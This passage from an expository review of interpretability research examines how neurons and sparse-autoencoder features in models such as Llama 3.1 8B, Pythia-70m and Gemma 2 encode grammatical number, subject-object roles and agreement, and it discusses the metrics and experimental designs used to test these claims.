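Here $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are the neuron's activations on one prompt and on its partner. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on the plural prompt and 1 on the singular one, and $m$ rises by 0.2 per unit of activation, its attribution is 0.4.

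The slope comes from a simplified copy of the model in which the attention weights, the normalisation and the scaling effect of SiLU stay fixed at their values for the prompt, so one backward pass is enough. The Llama 3 study of word classes used integrated gradients, which took ten passes. A gated block multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, and activation times slope counts such a product twice. (For $x^2$ at $x=3$, the value is 9, but $x$ times the slope is 18.) To correct for this, the method halves the gradient at each of these multiplications.

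To build a circuit, the team kept the neurons with the highest attributions, based on 300 pairs of prompts. They set all the others to their average activation and measured $m$ on 40 new pairs. Two ratios describe the result:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{rest}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

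In these formulas, $m_{\text{full}}$ is the value for the intact model, $m_{\text{none}}$ the value with every neuron at its average, $m_{\text{circuit}}$ the value with only the circuit working, and $m_{\text{rest}}$ the value with only the circuit switched off. Suppose these are 5, 1, 4.8 and 1.4. The faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95, and the completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

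According to the paper's summary, about 100 neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour. Near-perfect scores on both ratios took about 200, averaged over four types of sentence. Either figure is a tiny fraction of the model's 458,752 neurons, but the task is also narrow, since the neurons only have to indicate whether the subject is singular or plural. The attention blocks keep working and can carry that information from the noun to later words. The neurons outside the circuit keep their average activations, which probably still provide much of what the sentences have in common, including that a verb comes next.

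Circuit size also depends on the choice of unit. When the team built circuits from the dimensions of the feed-forward block's output instead of its hidden units, they needed about 100 times as many. Attributions vary more among hidden units, so a few units with very large attributions account for most of the effect. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B and 9B gave similar results.

The connections are less sparse than the neurons. The team started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and estimated how much each one affects the others. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

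This method almost guarantees that the circuit will contain no neurons for verbs in general. A neuron that signals that a verb comes next would have about the same activation on both prompts, so the first factor in its attribution would be close to zero. If it raised "have" and "has" equally, the second factor would also be zero. The circuit can therefore show how Llama represents number, but the absence of general verb neurons from the circuit is not evidence that Llama lacks them.

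### From the noun to the verb

The team also read the windows of the neurons in a larger circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries. This circuit, found with integrated gradients, has 500 members, counting a neuron once for each word at which it matters. Activations in Llama's gated blocks can be strongly negative or strongly positive, often on different kinds of text. The table shows some of the neurons, with layers numbered from 0 to 31.

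| Neuron | Word | Attribution | Text with strong activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, neuron 4140 | "secretaries" | 0.112 | Positive on plural nouns in several languages |
| Layer 19, neuron 12056 | "secretaries" | 0.151 | Negative on English plural subjects, such as "they" |
| Layer 30, neuron 11158 | "cars" | 0.516 | Positive on English "it", negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns |
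| Layer 29, neuron 10537 | "cars" | 0.357 | Positive or negative before forms of "be" in several languages |
| Layer 30, neuron 13476 | "cars" | 0.268 | Positive at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" |

The neurons that matter at the noun are mostly in the middle layers and carry the noun's number. Those that matter at "cars", just before the verb, are mostly in the last layers and carry the number of the verb to come. The five with the highest attributions at "cars" are all in layers 29 to 31. Since that word is the same in both prompts, a neuron can get a high attribution there only if it reflects something earlier in the sentence.

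Neuron 4140 also has an attribution of 0.039 at "near", although "near" has no plural. The neuron's activity there must depend on the noun before it, so attention has already passed some information about number from that noun to "near". The label "plural nouns" may also be too narrow, because one of the Russian examples is *sinimi*, a plural form of the adjective "deep blue". If the neuron fires as readily on plural adjectives as on plural nouns, it represents number rather than a word class.

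A language model described the same neuron quite differently. It labeled the positive side "words indicating qualities or categories" and mentioned a plural suffix only on the negative side. The descriptions come from an earlier project on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the circuit comes from the base version. Most neurons probably have the same function in both versions, but a label can also be wrong because the versions differ.

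Neuron 10537 is the closest of these to a next-word neuron. It fires before forms of "be" in more than one language. Its activation is negative before both Italian *siano* ("are") and the "'m" of "I'm", so it doesn't respond to a single token, and its sign doesn't neatly separate singular from plural. Some of its windows precede other verbs, but "mainly before 'be'" is a more accurate label than "before verbs" unless a count over many verbs shows otherwise.

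The evidence that Llama uses these neurons is strong for the circuit as a whole but weaker for each neuron. In the same paper's experiment on state capitals, changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The paper includes no such test for the agreement neurons. A direct test of neuron 4140's label would be to scale it up on singular nouns and check whether many different verbs become plural.

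### Subjects and objects in garden-path sentences

A noun's number is usually visible in the word itself, but whether it is a subject or an object depends on the rest of the sentence. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for units that distinguish subjects from objects. They used garden-path sentences, which at first seem to have one structure but turn out to have another.

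One of their prompts is "After the politician signed the bill". If "the bill" is the object of "signed", a comma can follow. If "signed" has no object, "the bill" is the subject of a new clause and "was" can follow. Replacing "signed" with "rejected" or "arrived" removes the ambiguity. "Rejected" needs an object, so "the bill" must be its object, while "arrived" can't take one, so "the bill" must be the subject of a new clause.

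Most of the experiments used Pythia-70m, which has only six layers. After the ambiguous prompts, the model gave the comma a higher probability than "was". Hanna and Mueller worked with features from sparse autoencoders because single neurons are often polysemantic. They estimated how much each feature affects the difference between the two probabilities and kept 65 features for this type of sentence. They labelled these by hand from the text windows where each feature was most active, because they had found that language models label grammatical features poorly.

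Most of the 65 features detect a single word and are in the embeddings or the first two layers. One fires only on "the", which is equally compatible with both readings, yet such features still affected which reading the model favoured. Other early features are slightly broader and fire on nouns or on past-tense verbs. Many features in later layers respond to grammatical structure. In layer 4 (layers are numbered 0 to 5), feature 14907 fires where a subordinate clause could end, and feature 8505 fires on objects and on nouns in prepositional phrases. Neither is a word-class feature. "Bill" is a noun in both readings, so a feature that fired on all nouns couldn't distinguish them.

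To test the labels, Hanna and Mueller changed the features while the model processed the ambiguous prompts. At "bill", they set the subject features to 2 and the object features to 0. They also turned the end-of-clause features on at "signed" and off at "bill". The model then favoured "was" over the comma. Changing random groups of features of the same size had no effect. In a second type of sentence, such as "The guitarist knew the song", the model favoured "was" before any changes, and the opposite changes made it favour a full stop. This is good evidence that the groups of features do what their labels suggest, although the test changed several groups at once.

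The features are only part of the mechanism. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the model's preference was about three and a half times its normal strength for the "signed the bill" sentences (faithfulness 3.48) and about a fifth of its normal strength for the "knew the song" sentences (0.20). In the "signed the bill" sentences, features outside the circuit must therefore usually weaken the preference. Getting faithfulness close to 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and more than 1,000 in Gemma 2 2B.

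On ambiguous prompts, more than half of the features for each reading were active, so Pythia-70m seems to represent both readings at once, with different strengths. A unit tied to one word class may therefore be active even when the model predicts another.

The features may also matter only for predicting the next word. Hanna and Mueller gave Gemma 2 2B complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" The answer is no, because someone fed the chicken to the boy. Gemma answered 83% of the questions correctly for one type of sentence and 71% for the other. But at most 0.2% of the features that mattered for these answers had also mattered for the next word, and changing the subject and object features made little difference to the answers. Many of the important features promoted "Yes" or "No". Units that control one grammatical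 prediction therefore may not be used in other tasks that depend on the same grammar.

### Plural nouns as the marked case

Both studies measured pairs of single tokens, which makes it hard to tell whether a unit affects a grammatical property or only a few words. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, addressed this by measuring number agreement on 367 verbs. For each verb, they computed the log ratio of the singular form's probability to the plural form's, then combined these values, giving likelier verbs more weight. A unit that affected only "is" and "are" would have little influence on this score.

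They looked for features by exchanging a feature's value between two sentences that differ in the subject's number. If $B$ is the score for singular verbs, the effect of giving a plural noun the feature value of its singular partner is

$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{\text{plural, changed}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

A strength of 0.5 means that this one change closes half of the gap between the two sentences. In sentences with phrases like "secretaries near the cars", removing the strongest plural feature from the noun's embedding closed 63% of the gap in Pythia-70m, 47% in Gemma 2 2B and 33% in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding it to a singular noun closed 26%, 25% and 67% of the gap in the same three models.

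Almost all the important features in the embeddings had high activations on plural nouns and low activations on singular ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural, with the singular as the default. In Pythia-70m, the most important effect of a plural noun was to suppress a feature near the output that promotes singular verbs.

This asymmetry could come partly from the autoencoders. They learn to represent each vector with few active features, and singular nouns are more common than plural ones in English, so marking only the plurals requires fewer active features even if the model itself treats singular and plural alike. Removing the plural feature had the stronger effect in Pythia and Gemma, which supports the researchers' interpretation, but Llama showed the opposite pattern on these sentences.

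Several of Pythia's plural features cover only some plurals. One is most active on words for people ("citizens", "workers"), another on words for objects ("lamps", "trucks"), and a third on words to do with art, learning and religion ("poems", "churches"). They all make plural verbs more likely, but each looks more like a list of related words than a representation of the plural. The two larger models had fewer such features, and in each model the same one was strongest in all three types of sentence tested. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders sometimes split one property into several features, so Pythia's representation may be less fragmented than it appears.

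The features near the output are more general. One raises the scores of "are", "have", "include", "describe" and many other verbs. "Plural verb" is a better label for this feature than "infinitive". "Include" and "describe" fit both labels, but the feature also promotes "were", French *sont* and Portuguese *são*, which are not infinitives.

Changing a unit is not enough to establish its role. For example, setting feature 961 in layer 4 of Pythia-70m to a high value strongly promoted plural verbs. But in sentences such as "The athletes that the manager likes", its normal value depended on whether "manager" was singular or plural, while the next verb has to agree with "athletes". The model therefore doesn't use this feature to make that verb plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov now also require a feature's normal values to separate the relevant singular and plural sentences.

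They found two routes by which number reaches the verb. It can pass directly from the subject to the last word before the verb, or go first through the word right after the subject, where Llama's neuron 4140 was also active. In Pythia-70m, the second route copies the main subject's number onto every word of a relative clause. This causes errors after prompts such as "The lawyers that the minister", where the next verb should agree with "minister". Removing the copied feature made singular verbs more likely there. A window count would make a neuron that fires at "minister" because of "lawyers" look unreliable, although its activity accurately reflects a noun further back.

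### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

In English, determiners and reflexive pronouns agree in number, as verbs do. English has "this lamp" but "these lamps", and "the girl saw herself" but "the girls saw themselves". If a model represents agreement in general, the same units should respond to all three kinds. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) tested this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Its units are dimensions of a layer's output, not neurons in the strict sense.

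The team used 67 grammatical constructions, each with 1,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence. For each construction, they recorded every unit's activation at the end of the sentence and kept the 1% of units whose activation size differed most reliably between the two versions. The selected units therefore respond to a violation after it has occurred, and they do not necessarily help the model predict a word or represent whether a noun is plural.

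The selection was stable, with sets chosen from separate halves of the sentences for one construction overlapping by 63% to 95%. The overlap was about 1% when the selection compared correct sentences with other correct sentences. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units.

The losses behind these averages vary widely between models. Accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma 3 4B and 12.72 in Mistral 7B, but by only 0.76 in DeepSeek 7B. The other four models lost between 3.92 and 5.54 points. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss would be 3.9 points. The weak effect in DeepSeek may mean that other units can take over, or that its grammatical information doesn't align with single dimensions.

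The sets of units for different kinds of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23%, while those for agreement and for other constructions overlapped by only 6% to 8%. The highest overlap, 86%, was between two tests of determiner-noun agreement. One test created the error by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner, so the units can't simply be responding to the form of one word.

However, some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word rather than to grammar. The team also replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with words of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, which is close to the lowest overlap between different kinds of agreement and well above the overlap with other constructions.

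In Gemma, agreement units for Russian and English overlapped by about 10%, and those for Chinese and English by about 2%. Across 57 languages, units for subject-verb agreement overlapped more between languages with similar grammar. This is hard to explain if the units only respond to lists of particular words, although related languages also share many words and parts of words.

An overlap doesn't show that both constructions depend on the shared units. Like the Llama 3 study of word classes, this study compared each set with random units but did not check whether removing the units for one construction affects the others. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) made this comparison for two types of rule. One type follows normal grammar, while the other depends only on word position.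 For example, one positional rule requires "doesn't" to be the fifth word ("a woman reads a doesn't chapter"). Six models judged sentences after seeing ten examples.

The units for the two types of rule overlapped little, and removing either set reduced accuracy most on its own type of rule. Removing the units for normal grammar also affected judgments about sentences made of invented words, so these units are unlikely to rely on a list of familiar words. But the incorrect sentences for normal grammar had their last two words swapped, as in "a woman reads chapter a", so some of these units may simply detect an article at the end of a sentence.

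### A word class, a contrast or a list of words

The clearest agreement units encode the contrast between singular and plural, while the garden-path features encode the contrast between subject and object. Some units are closer to word lists, such as the features for "the" and for plural words for people, and neuron 10537 may be mostly about "be". The early features in Pythia-70m that fire on nouns or on past-tense verbs come closest to word classes, but they respond to the current word, not the next one.

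The agreement studies were unlikely to find a unit that anticipates verbs in general. Solinsky and Pakhomov's score even penalizes changes to the total probability of the verbs they tested. This makes sense in a study of number, but it lowers the score of any feature that makes verbs in general more or less likely.

An experiment that separates the three possibilities has to measure both the total probability of all verbs and the balance between singular and plural forms. The table shows how the probabilities after a plural subject might change when a researcher switches off each of three units.

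| Unit switched off | "are" | "is" | Other plural verbs | Other singular verbs | All verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 2% | 18% | 2% | 40% |
| Unit for verbs in general | 9% | 1% | 9% | 1% | 20% |
| Unit for plural number | 4% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 40% |
| Unit for the word "are" | 4% | 16% | 18% | 2% | 40% |

*Invented figures.*

A researcher who compares only "are" and "is" cannot tell a unit for number from a unit for one word. A unit for verbs would also seem to do nothing, because it leaves the ratio between the two forms unchanged. The researcher should therefore test other verbs too, including some that were not used to find the unit. Otherwise, a unit for a long list of words could be mistaken for a unit for a category.

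The word "deer" is a useful test for units that respond to the current word. Its embedding is the same in "one deer" and "two deer", so a unit that only stores a list of plural words would respond equally to both. A unit for plural number should respond more to "two deer", while a unit for nouns should respond to both, and to singular nouns such as "lamp".

Hanna and Mueller's unambiguous prompts could help find next-word units. "After the politician rejected the bill" and "After the politician arrived the bill" end in the same two words, but a comma fits the first and a verb fits the second. A researcher could trace a circuit in Llama for the total probability of verbs minus that of punctuation, then check whether the same neurons matter in other sentences where a verb comes next. Pythia-70m would be a poor choice because it gave "was" and the comma nearly equal probabilities after "arrived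 the bill".
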